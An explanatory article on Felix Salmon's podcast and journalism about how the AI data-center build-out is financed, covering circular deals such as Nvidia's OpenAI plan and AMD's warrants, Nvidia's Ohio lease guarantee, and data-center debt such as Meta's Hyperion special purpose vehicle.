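# Felix Salmon on circular deals and debt financing in the AI build-out

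## Felix Salmon and his commentary on AI finance

Felix Salmon (born 1972) is a British-American financial journalist, a senior writer at Bloomberg News and a host of *Slate Money*, a weekly podcast about business and finance. Since September 2025, he and his co-hosts have often discussed how companies pay for the AI build-out, the construction of data centers to train and run AI models. Most of the worry is about two parts of that financing. AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another, in what the press calls circular deals, and the builders borrow a growing share of the money, sometimes through separate entities whose debts do not appear in the builders' accounts.

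### Career

Salmon moved from the United Kingdom to the United States in 1997 and began blogging in 1999 for the wire service Bridge News. Early in his career he also worked for the economist Nouriel Roubini, the finance magazine Euromoney, and Condé Nast's now-closed business magazine Portfolio. In 2009 he joined Reuters as a finance blogger and stayed five years. He wrote a good deal there about the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2012 he won a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism.

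In April 2014 Salmon left Reuters for Fusion, a television channel and website for younger viewers, backed by Univision and Disney. *Slate Money* started the next month, with Salmon, the Slate columnist Jordan Weissmann and the blogger Cathy O'Neil as hosts. His regular co-hosts are now Emily Peck and Elizabeth Spiers.

Salmon left Fusion in January 2018 and became chief financial correspondent at Axios that August. His book *The Phoenix Economy*, about work and money after the pandemic, came out in 2023. On May 16, 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *Axios chief financial correspondent Salmon is departing* that he would leave at the end of the month. He started at Bloomberg in September, and Roush (2025) reported the appointment on October 22 in *Bloomberg hires Salmon as senior writer*. He had only just joined Bloomberg when Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced its largest investment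 in a customer.

### The record on AI finance

Little of what Salmon has said about AI finance is available as text. Full transcripts of the podcast are hard to find, and Slate's one-paragraph episode descriptions cover the hosts as a group. They show that Salmon took part in a conversation about a topic such as Alphabet's bonds, and sometimes the general direction of that conversation, but rarely who held which view. For example, the description for February 14, 2026 credits Salmon alone with defending knockoff goods, but all three hosts with explaining the bond.

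Other writers have also covered the subject for two of Salmon's employers, Axios and Bloomberg. His Axios author page, *Felix Salmon*, lists nothing later than a newsletter of May 30, 2025, so Axios' October article *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* (2025) is not his. Emily Forgash and Agnee Ghosh wrote Bloomberg's widely shared October 2025 article on circular deals. Callanan and Seligson (2025) wrote Bloomberg's December story on the rush to lend to data centers, *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*.

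These are the items that carry Salmon's name or come from his podcast, in order from his last weeks at Axios to June 2026.

| Date | Outlet | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2025 | Axios | How AI could end the ETF boom | AI and exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares |
| Sept. 27, 2025 | Slate | Three-Headed AI Unicorn | Nvidia's announced $100 billion investment in OpenAI |
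| Nov. 1, 2025 | Slate | A Second Gold Toilet!? | OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control |
| Nov. 22, 2025 | Slate | Good Riddance to Larry Summers | Whether "bubble" is the right word for the AI market |
| Dec. 13, 2025 | Slate | Disney Gets Ahead of the Darth Vader Porn | Disney's $1 billion investment in OpenAI; possible trillion-dollar stock listings |
| Jan. 3, 2026 | Slate | Schrödinger's Equities | AI's role in the US stock market in 2025 |
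| Feb. 7, 2026 | Slate | Di-SaaS-ter Market | The fall in software shares after an Anthropic release |
| Feb. 14, 2026 | Slate | 100 More Years of Google | Alphabet's 100-year bond |
| Feb. 28, 2026 | Slate | Permanent Temporary Tariff Regime | Blue Owl Capital and a panic in private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers) |
| Apr. 4, 2026 | Slate | Spice World | OpenAI's $122 billion investment round |
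| Apr. 18, 2026 | Slate | Allbirds Aren't Real | A sneaker company's switch to AI infrastructure |
| May 2, 2026 | Slate | Google Gets Its Bag | Alphabet's $110 billion in first-quarter revenue |
| May 16, 2026 | Slate | We Need to Talk About Kevin (Warsh) | The importance of chips to the world economy |
| May 23, 2026 | Slate | Theories on Trump's Trading Frenzy | SpaceX's stock listing (subscribers' segment) |
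| June 6, 2026 | Slate | The Index Fund Problemtunity | Alphabet's $80 billion share sale; index funds' exposure to AI |
| June 13, 2026 | Slate | We Hate the Inflation | Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI (subscribers' segment) |

The Blue Owl item belongs here because that firm also finances data centers, though Slate's description of the episode does not mention AI.

Most of the descriptions include the question the hosts discussed but not their answer. Slate did summarize their view in the Allbirds episode, writing that they explained why an "absurd-sounding venture" was clever financial engineering. They were more doubtful about Alphabet. Its first-quarter revenue was enormous, partly because AI companies needed its computing power, but the hosts gave reasons not to treat that revenue as a sign of future growth.

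The hosts' subjects also changed. In late 2025 they mostly talked about companies taking stakes in OpenAI. By 2026 they were also discussing Alphabet, which was raising money from the public markets even though it is one of the richest companies in the world. They talked first about its 100-year bond and then about its sale of new shares, $10 billion of them to Berkshire Hathaway.

### Episodes about AI itself

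Salmon and his co-hosts devoted their entire March 14, 2026 episode to AI. The central idea came from their guest, the technologist and journalist Paul Ford. In Slate's *A.I. Is a Hyperobject*, Ford described AI as something that "touches everything in unknowable ways." The philosopher Timothy Morton coined the word hyperobject for things like global warming that are too spread out in time and space for anyone to see whole. Ford also discussed vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it, and what that could change for small businesses and large corporations. The conversation ended with wars fought with AI. The episode bears on finance only indirectly, in that forecasts of what AI will earn are shaky if nobody can see the whole of what it touches.

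A week earlier the hosts had discussed the clash between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as the military came to rely more on AI. In January they discussed a lawsuit over the AI tools that employers use to screen job applicants. The plaintiffs wanted the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit reports, to apply to those tools, and the hosts talked about why that could be good. In October 2025 they had discussed "996," a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, which some Silicon Valley companies had adopted from China as the AI race sped up.

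One of these stories does relate to the deals. In December 2025, Disney invested in OpenAI as part of a billion-dollar agreement centered on Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The agreement included a license that limited how people could use Disney's characters on Sora. On March 28, 2026, the hosts discussed OpenAI's sudden decision to shut down Sora's consumer service, little more than three months after the agreement.

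(Peck interviewed the economist Daron Acemoglu about AI and jobs on April 28, 2026, but Salmon was not part of that episode.)

### Why AI needs so much capital

An AI data center is a large building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network equipment to keep them running. In a September 2025 interview in *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst* (Thompson, 2025), the investor Paul Kedrosky put the chips at a little over half of the total cost. Chips age much faster than walls and power lines, so an owner has to earn back more than half of the investment before newer chips make the old ones less valuable.

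Several companies are usually involved in one data center. A chip maker, most often Nvidia, supplies the processors. A developer puts up the building and may keep it as landlord. An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic pays for the computing power by the hour or under a contract of several years. The legal owner may be a separate entity. According to Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose*, the company with its logo on the building often sets one up to hold the chips, the building and the debt.

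An operator normally stands between the chip maker and the AI company and runs the computers. The largest of these cloud and data center companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, are called *hyperscalers*. Most of them can draw on very profitable older businesses. According to Kedrosky's list of funding sources, which Asia Times (2025) reprinted in August 2025, internal cash flow was still the main source for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, although debt was playing a growing role.

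A *neocloud* is a newer company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents out their computing power, without an advertising or retail business to support it. CoreWeave, the best-known example, used to mine cryptocurrency and listed on the stock market in March 2025. The Atlantic's *Something Ominous Is Happening in the AI Economy* reported that its contracts included a $22 billion partnership with OpenAI and a $14 billion deal with Meta, but that it had no profits and billions of dollars of debt. The difference from a hyperscaler matters to lenders because, if demand for computing falls, Microsoft can keep paying its debts from software sales, whereas CoreWeave depends on customers who rent its computing power. Much bigger companies have since entered the category. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, Lorica (2026) and the investor Evangelos Simoudis discussed whether cheap capital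 and growing demand could sustain SpaceX's emerging neocloud business.

### Spending against revenue

Estimates of AI spending in 2025 were a little under $400 billion. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Goldman Sachs expected $390 billion of capital expenditure. The podcast episode *What If AI Is a Bubble?* (2025) gave a projection of $375 billion worldwide, rising to nearly $500 billion in 2026. The notes to Thompson's interview with Kedrosky, *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst* (2025), put spending by American technology companies alone at $300 billion to $400 billion, more in nominal dollars than any group of companies had ever spent on anything. These companies were "not remotely close" to earning $400 billion from AI.

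Spending in 2026 has far exceeded that projection. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion this year, according to company figures in Fortune (October 2026), *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. These totals include some non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, so they are not strictly comparable with the Goldman estimate, but spending is clearly above it.

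Revenue has grown faster than spending, but from a much smaller base. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year before, The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That implies about $3.5 billion for the same quarter of 2025. At those rates, the four big companies were spending close to $30 for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2025 and now spend about $18. The gap in dollars has still widened, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter, $10.9 billion, was larger than its revenue. Anthropic's filing for a stock listing similarly shows what Lorica called explosive revenue growth alongside mounting commitments to pay for computing.

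This comparison is rough because OpenAI is one company among many, and a data center bought this year should earn money for several years. Adding up every company's AI revenue would not give a fairer total, because it would count some money twice. When OpenAI uses its customers' money to pay Microsoft for computing, both companies record that money as revenue.

### Vendor financing and circular deals

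An AI company that spends more than it earns has to get the difference from somebody, and its suppliers have an obvious reason to help. *Vendor financing* is a loan, investment or guarantee that a seller provides to help a customer buy from it. The practice is old and ordinary. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars.

A *circular deal* is an arrangement in which a supplier puts money into a customer that spends much of it on the supplier's products, directly or through a third company. The standard example is the Nvidia investment that Salmon and his co-hosts discussed in September 2025, which was to help OpenAI build data centers full of Nvidia's chips. Vendor financing is a broader term. It also covers a chip maker guaranteeing a customer's rent, which is not circular because the chip maker has put no money in. Berkshire Hathaway's purchase of Alphabet shares is neither,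 because Berkshire is not Alphabet's equipment supplier.

Journalists often use "circular" more loosely, for the whole web of investments and contracts among AI companies. Fortune described just ten interlocked companies, in which the large ones invest in the upstarts and the upstarts spend the money on the large ones' products or services. A passage in Naked Capitalism's *Yet More AI Bubble Worries, Now on Debt Side* (2025) calls this "roundabouting" and focuses mainly on the lenders. The companies that finance one another's expansion are also the data centers' tenants, and they make up a very large share of that market. A lender with loans on several buildings may therefore rely on the same few companies for all of them.

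## How the circular deals work

In the September 27, 2025 episode of *Slate Money*, "Three-Headed AI Unicorn," Salmon, Spiers and Peck discussed Nvidia's investment in OpenAI with Bloomberg journalist Max Chafkin. The companies had announced the deal five days earlier. Slate says the four examined its complexities and why it "might feed the argument that the AI boom is a bubble." This description does not establish that Salmon thinks the boom is a bubble.

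### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

The announcement was a letter of intent, which describes what two companies plan to do but usually does not bind them. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's systems. Companies measure data centers by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In return, Nvidia (2025) said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed," starting in the second half of 2026.

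According to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, Nvidia would pay in ten installments of $10 billion. The first would value OpenAI at $500 billion, and each later one would use OpenAI's valuation at the time. OpenAI would lease the chips instead of paying for them up front. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said, "Most of the money will go back to Nvidia."

The companies expected to settle the details within weeks, but they never did. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that the deal was still unsigned and that Nvidia had said in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed on expected terms." By February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was saying the $100 billion was "never a commitment," according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). He still promised to invest "a great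 deal of money," according to Quartz's *Nvidia tries to keep OpenAI rich without a $100 billion commitment*.

In *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus saw the retreat as a sign of a coming collapse. He wrote that Nvidia was now hinting at something closer to $20 billion and that OpenAI was spending many billions a year more than it earned. But OpenAI raised $122 billion that spring, including $30 billion from Nvidia.

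### A worked example

Suppose Nvidia had invested the full $100 billion and sold $400 billion of equipment for the 10 gigawatts. The $400 billion is a round but realistic figure. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an Nvidia post from August 2026, puts the expected revenue from equipping a 4.25-gigawatt site at $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) estimated the total cost of the 10 gigawatts at $500 billion to $600 billion.

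| | Per gigawatt | 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Nvidia sells equipment | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| Outside money needed for the equipment | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| Total cost, as estimated by Evans | $50–60 billion | $500–600 billion |
| Outside money needed for everything | $40–50 billion | $400–500 billion |

Nvidia's investment would pay for a quarter of the equipment it sells for the project and at most a fifth of the project's total cost. The rest would have to come from OpenAI's customers, lenders and other investors. The loop cannot fund itself, because the equipment alone requires three dollars of outside money for every dollar Nvidia invests.

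The example also shows why Nvidia would want such a deal. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* gave Nvidia's profit margin as 75%. If that margin subtracts only the cost of making its products, Nvidia keeps $30 billion from a $40 billion sale. If its $10 billion of OpenAI shares then became worthless, Nvidia would still be $20 billion ahead, as long as someone had paid for the equipment. With a lease, the payments are spread over several years, and the owner of the chips bears the risk that they stop.

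The arrangement also raises Nvidia's reported revenue. If Nvidia cut its price by $10 billion, it would report $30 billion of revenue per gigawatt. If it buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares instead, it reports $40 billion and records the shares as an asset. This is a fair picture if the shares are worth $10 billion. If they are worth much less, Nvidia has in effect given OpenAI a discount that Nvidia's accounts don't show as one.

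### Oracle's $300 billion contract

In September 2025 OpenAI also announced a five-year, $300 billion deal with Oracle, under which Oracle provides data centers full of chips and OpenAI pays to use them. The deal averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's entire revenue would be $40 billion a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

Under this contract, Oracle sells a service to OpenAI and does not invest in it, so the contract alone is not circular. It becomes part of a loop when Nvidia invests in OpenAI, because Oracle spends much of what OpenAI pays it on Nvidia's chips. *The Roundabout*, a newsletter essay by scenarica, traces the money from Nvidia through OpenAI to Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave and back to Nvidia.

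Oracle's main difficulty is that it has to buy chips and prepare buildings before OpenAI pays to use them. In early 2026 it was trying to raise $50 billion. Most of OpenAI's payments are probably still to come. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply total costs of about $21 billion, and payments to Oracle alone would average $15 billion a quarter.

### AMD's warrants

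AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI *warrants*, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, often once certain conditions are met. The warrants cover up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, at one cent each, a price that Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game* calls nominal.

OpenAI earns the shares in batches. The first batch depends on the delivery of one gigawatt of AMD's chips, planned for the second half of 2026, and the last depends on purchases reaching six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, up to $600. At that price the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to help pay for the chips.

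AMD is in effect offering OpenAI a rebate that grows if the deal makes AMD more valuable. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company. But AMD spends no cash, and it owes OpenAI nothing if OpenAI never buys the chips. American accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a reduction in revenue, so the discount is easier to see than in Nvidia's plan.

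### CoreWeave, Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns part of the company, and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else. Tunguz valued Nvidia's stake at $3 billion in 2025, when CoreWeave had spent $7.5 billion on Nvidia's processors. The separate capacity agreement is worth up to $6.3 billion and runs through 2032.

OpenAI rents from CoreWeave under $22 billion of contracts. Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise gives CoreWeave's lenders only limited comfort, because even if all of it went toward replacing OpenAI's business, it would cover less than a third.

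According to the German broadcaster DW, Nvidia has since made similar deals with several neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Nebius, investing in them and also buying cloud capacity from them.

### The Ohio guarantee

By July 2026 Nvidia was discussing another way to support OpenAI, which wanted to lease a data center campus in southern Ohio. The developer, SB Energy, is backed by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Axios, citing The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for the project and separately finance $350 billion of chip purchases. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default jumped.

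The agreement Nvidia signed on August 17 was smaller. Its guarantee is limited to $105 billion and covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to support another 3.75. SB Energy will build and own the campus. OpenAI will rent it for 20 years and, with some exceptions, fill it with Nvidia's systems. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026).

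Nvidia calls the arrangement a *residual-value guarantee* in its filing. Such a guarantee normally covers the shortfall if an asset, such as a leased car, is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. In Ohio, Nvidia may have to pay much earlier, if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its rent. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. If the guaranteed value of a lease were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to pay Nvidia back.

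Nvidia seems to be backing OpenAI's rent as well as the buildings, although Dina concluded that it is backing only the buildings. In its own post, Nvidia describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) highlights a clause that ends the guarantee if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Such a rating would change OpenAI's ability to borrow in its own name but wouldn't make the buildings worth more, so the guarantee is mostly a substitute for the credit rating that OpenAI lacks.

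OpenAI's promise to repay is weak protection, because Nvidia would need it just when OpenAI had stopped paying its rent. Nvidia could not count on recovering much, though State of AI goes a little far in treating the promise as impossible to collect on. A company can miss payments and recover, and creditors often get something back in a bankruptcy.

Much more depends on finding another tenant. Nvidia argues that its chips suit many kinds of customers, so a cloud company or another AI lab could take over the site. This is plausible if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes. If OpenAI fails because demand for AI computing has fallen, other tenants will be scarce and Nvidia will also be selling fewer chips. Nobody has yet tried to find a new tenant for a campus of this size.

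Nvidia is risking up to about $25 billion per gigawatt in Ohio, compared with $10 billion under the 2025 plan. But it may never have to pay anything under the Ohio guarantee, whereas it would have paid the $10 billion regardless. Its exposure also builds up as the data centers open between 2028 and 2030, then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The most it could owe on all of them was $118 billion, up from $3.5 billion earlier in the year, before the Ohio deal.

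Huang later resigned, on November 12, after reports about his personal relationships (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). Kress, the finance chief and his interim replacement, had challenged some of his bets, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026). Days later she said that the Ohio guarantee takes effect only once the financing, land, power and chip orders are in place, which she called a clarification of existing terms (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*). She also told analysts that Nvidia was looking hard at which companies it wanted to help.

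### Vendor financing and sham sales

The most serious charge against circular deals is that the sales are not real. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, illustrated this with two startups that secretly agree to inflate each other's revenue. Each buys advertising from the other, so both report higher sales although neither has gained a customer. This practice, known as *round-tripping*, works by deceiving investors.

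The AI deals differ from that. OpenAI wants the chips and uses them to serve paying customers. Most of the money for the chips has to come from outside the loop, as the worked example shows. The companies also announced the deals themselves, often in press releases.

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, has compared Nvidia's support for its customers to practices at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Burry was also betting that Nvidia's shares would fall, according to Global Finance. His comparison is weak on the central point, because Enron hid its liabilities, while Nvidia has disclosed the existence and limits of its guarantees. Still, the August filing did not give the guaranteed value of each lease in Ohio, so outsiders know the most Nvidia could lose but cannot estimate how much it is likely to lose.

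Some loops also depend less on outsiders than Nvidia's plan did. Microsoft and Nvidia together invested about $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. The two suppliers put in half of what they are due to receive, compared with a quarter in the worked example.

### The telecom suppliers of the late 1990s

An honest deal can still go badly wrong. In the late 1990s, makers of telecom equipment such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy their equipment. The equipment and networks were real, but customers did not arrive fast enough to pay for them. According to Tunguz, fiber networks were using less than 0.002% of their capacity. As the borrowers failed, the suppliers could not collect 33% to 80% of their loans.

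Nvidia is in a much stronger position than those suppliers were. It earned $64.9 billion in its most recent quarter, so two quarters of profit would cover the full $118 billion of guarantees. It also says that AI labs are short of computing power, whereas the fiber networks sat empty. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's revenue growth is consistent with the claim.

Most of Nvidia's sales do not depend on this kind of support either. Kress expects the major AI labs to provide about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026. That figure may understate the labs' importance, because cloud companies also buy chips to rent to them. Fortune reported that three customers accounted for 52% of Nvidia's sales in one quarter of 2025. Analysts believed they were Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Microsoft's purchases depend partly on what OpenAI needs.

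The comparison has become more worrying since 2025. Nvidia originally planned to buy shares, and a shareholder can lose only what it has already paid. A guarantee is closer to the telecom suppliers' loans, because the supplier takes the loss when the customer fails. The assets are also less durable. Fiber laid in 1999 was still useful when demand caught up, but chips that sit idle for several years will be out of date.

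### Is circularity itself a fault?

Defenders of the deals can grant that money moves in a circle, but they argue that something useful gets built along the way. OpenAI gets computing power it could not otherwise afford, and Nvidia gets a customer and a share of that customer's success. Nvidia also knows more than most investors about demand for computing, so its willingness to invest could be useful information.

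Nvidia is not a neutral judge of whether OpenAI is a good investment. It earns a large margin on every chip, so it can profit from an investment that would be bad for anybody else. Other investors may take its money as a sign that OpenAI is sound, when Nvidia is investing partly to sell chips. And if each company's fortunes depend on the other's, a problem at one quickly hurts the other.

Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing, writing in its post, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is right on a strict definition, but the risk is much the same. The guarantee lets OpenAI rent a campus that lenders would not finance as cheaply on OpenAI's credit alone, and Nvidia expects to sell $150 billion or more of equipment as a result.

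The amount of money coming in from outside the arrangement matters more. Fortune (2026) described the Ohio campus as a test of whether AI can bring in enough outside revenue to justify the spending the industry is financing itself. If businesses and consumers pay OpenAI enough to cover its rent, Nvidia's guarantee will expire unused. The first of the Ohio data centers should open in 2028.

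## How debt pays for data centers

Salmon's own opinion of AI borrowing does not seem to be on record. He and his co-hosts discussed Alphabet's 100-year bond on February 14, 2026, explaining the company's calculation and the market's response, according to Slate's *100 More Years of Google*. On February 28, they discussed Blue Owl's part in the private credit panic.

The 100-year bond raised £1 billion, or about $1.37 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had just announced capital spending of up to $185 billion for the year, so the bond would cover less than three days of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet also sold ordinary dollar bonds that week, seeking $15 billion and raising $20 billion.

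### Why the builders turned to debt

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly out of their profits. Callanan and Seligson reported that this suited them because they wanted to move quickly, but that the spending had grown large enough to strain even the biggest companies. Bloomberg's *AI's $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (2026) puts the total cost of the build-out at more than $3 trillion, and no technology company was prepared to pay its share with cash alone.

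By July 2026 Alphabet had reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Free cash flow is the money a business has left after its running costs and capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings. Borrowing spares existing shareholders from splitting future profits with new ones.

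Lenders were also eager, at least in 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Naked Capitalism, some money managers made billion-dollar gains on data center debt within days, before anyone could use the buildings. Financiers also earned far bigger fees from private deals than from ordinary bond sales, which probably helps explain why the deals have become so elaborate.

### How much they have borrowed

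Companies had issued $599 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by late November, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $226 billion, according to the Chinese outlet 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Most of the borrowers are investment-grade, meaning rating agencies think they are unlikely to default.

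Other counts are higher. Axios reported that Goldman Sachs counted $322 billion for 2025 and, by July, $489 billion for 2026. A Federal Reserve measure is above $680 billion, even though it leaves out some of the debt that companies sell privately to large investors. The totals differ because there is no agreed definition of AI debt, and they can't be added together because they overlap. The two counts that cover both 2025 and 2026 show that borrowing has risen steeply.

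The money comes through four main channels, which differ in who owes it and what will repay it.

| Channel | Who owes the money | What repays it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | The hyperscaler | Income from its whole business | Alphabet's $20 billion sale in February 2026 |
| Bank project loans | The owner of the data center | Rent from the tenant | About $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico |
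| Private credit | Often a separate legal entity | Rent, often with a guarantee | $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion |
| Loans secured on chips | A neocloud or an entity it sets up | Fees from renting out the chips | Part of CoreWeave's debt |

**Hyperscaler bonds** are the simplest form of this debt. If one of Alphabet's data centers fails, Alphabet still has to repay its bondholders, and it can use its advertising income. Ren (2025), in *An AI Bubble?*, counted $93 billion of bonds sold by five hyperscalers by November 11, 2025, more than in the previous three years combined. The Bank of England expects more than $305 billion of these bonds in 2026, or around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

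A **bank project loan** pays for one site. The lenders can usually claim that site and its rent but not the developer's other property, so they care a lot about who the tenant is. In November 2025, about 20 banks arranged the New Mexico loan for a campus that Oracle will rent, according to DSHR's Blog (2025). Banks were also providing $38 billion for sites that Vantage Data Centers is developing in Texas and Wisconsin.

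Private credit grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks pulled back from some kinds of lending and investment funds took their place. Axios explained in October 2025 that these funds have a lot of money to invest and favor projects that need a lot of it.

**Loans secured on chips** are the riskiest of the four for a lender because the collateral loses value quickly. The Atlantic reported that CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt in late 2025, more than half of it due within a year. The company expected $5 billion of revenue and about $20 billion of spending that year. Some of its loans went to new legal entities that existed only to borrow.

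Lenders can ask for a put option on the chips, which is a right to sell them at an agreed price. A forum post, *Datacenter Financing*, quotes Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine as calling this probably the great financial innovation of the AI age in the debt markets. The option helps only if the company that sold it can still pay when chip prices fall, so a chip maker would be an awkward choice because the same fall could hurt its own finances.

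No single debt market is large enough to finance the data centers. Callanan and Seligson counted at least $175 billion of U.S. data center credit deals in 2025 by mid-December. Scott Wilcoxen, a banker at JPMorgan, told them that the deals had outgrown the usual markets for property and project debt and that "it's going to take all of them."

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta is developing Hyperion, a data center campus in rural Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, which roughly doubled its debt, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025). Morgan Stanley then proposed that another party borrow the money for Hyperion.

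That borrower is a *special purpose vehicle*, a separate legal entity set up to own one project and carry its debt. The deal has four parts:

1. Meta and Blue Owl own the data center together. Blue Owl put in about $3 billion for 80%, and Meta kept 20% in return for $1.3 billion it had already spent.
2. Blue Owl set up an entity called Beignet Investor LLC, which sold $27 billion of bonds to investors, as Wong and Woods (2025) reported for NPR.
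3. Meta rents the data center, and its rent repays the bonds. It can decide every four years whether to renew.
4. If Meta leaves, the owners sell the site, and Meta covers any shortfall from an agreed sum under a residual-value guarantee like Nvidia's in Ohio. The Indicator from Planet Money's *Who's financing Meta's massive AI data center?* (2025) describes both the renewals and the guarantee.

The $27 billion is Beignet's debt and does not appear as borrowing in Meta's accounts. Meta must record a lease as a liability, but only once the lease begins and only for the years it expects to stay. If the rent were $2.5 billion a year, a four-year lease would add at most $10 billion to Meta's liabilities, much less than the $27 billion of bonds or what a 25-year lease would add.

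Investors would be unlikely to lend for decades against a four-year lease alone, so they rely mainly on the guarantee. The bondholders would lose money only if Meta could not pay or if the guarantee fell short of the debt. Blue Owl could lose some or all of its $3 billion, depending on the size of the agreed sum. Dhaval Shah, a director at the rating agency S&P, told NPR that Meta wanted a partner to "share ownership risk," but Meta seems to have kept most of that risk.

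Meta will pay roughly $6.5 billion in extra financing costs to keep the debt off its balance sheet, according to City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. Spread over 25 years, that would be $260 million a year, or about 1% of the amount borrowed. In return, Meta reports less debt and can leave without having to find a buyer itself. That is a high price for a company that could have sold more of its own bonds, and the right to leave is worth less because Meta has guaranteed the sale price.

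Other companies use the same basic structure. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls it "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), because the promises work like debt but mostly stay off the companies' balance sheets. At the end of 2025, the five largest American hyperscalers had promised $969 billion in future data center rent, according to a Moody's count cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). About two-thirds was for leases that had not begun. By July 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the major hyperscalers' "hidden debts" at $1.65 trillion.

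The Bank of England's figure is larger still, at just over $4 trillion. It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and includes their ordinary debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment and services. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this is not an estimate of losses. The companies will get computing power in return for much of the money.

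### Debt that depends on OpenAI

Hyperion's investors are relying on Meta, which earns large profits from advertising. A good deal of other data center debt depends on OpenAI, which still spends more than it earns.

In November 2025 the Financial Times counted about $96 billion of debt that OpenAI's partners owed or were arranging. The partners included SoftBank, Oracle, CoreWeave, Blue Owl and the data center developers Crusoe and Vantage. OpenAI does not owe this money, but the partners need payments from OpenAI, or a rise in the value of its shares, to repay the debt comfortably. The $38 billion for Vantage's sites is probably the largest item.

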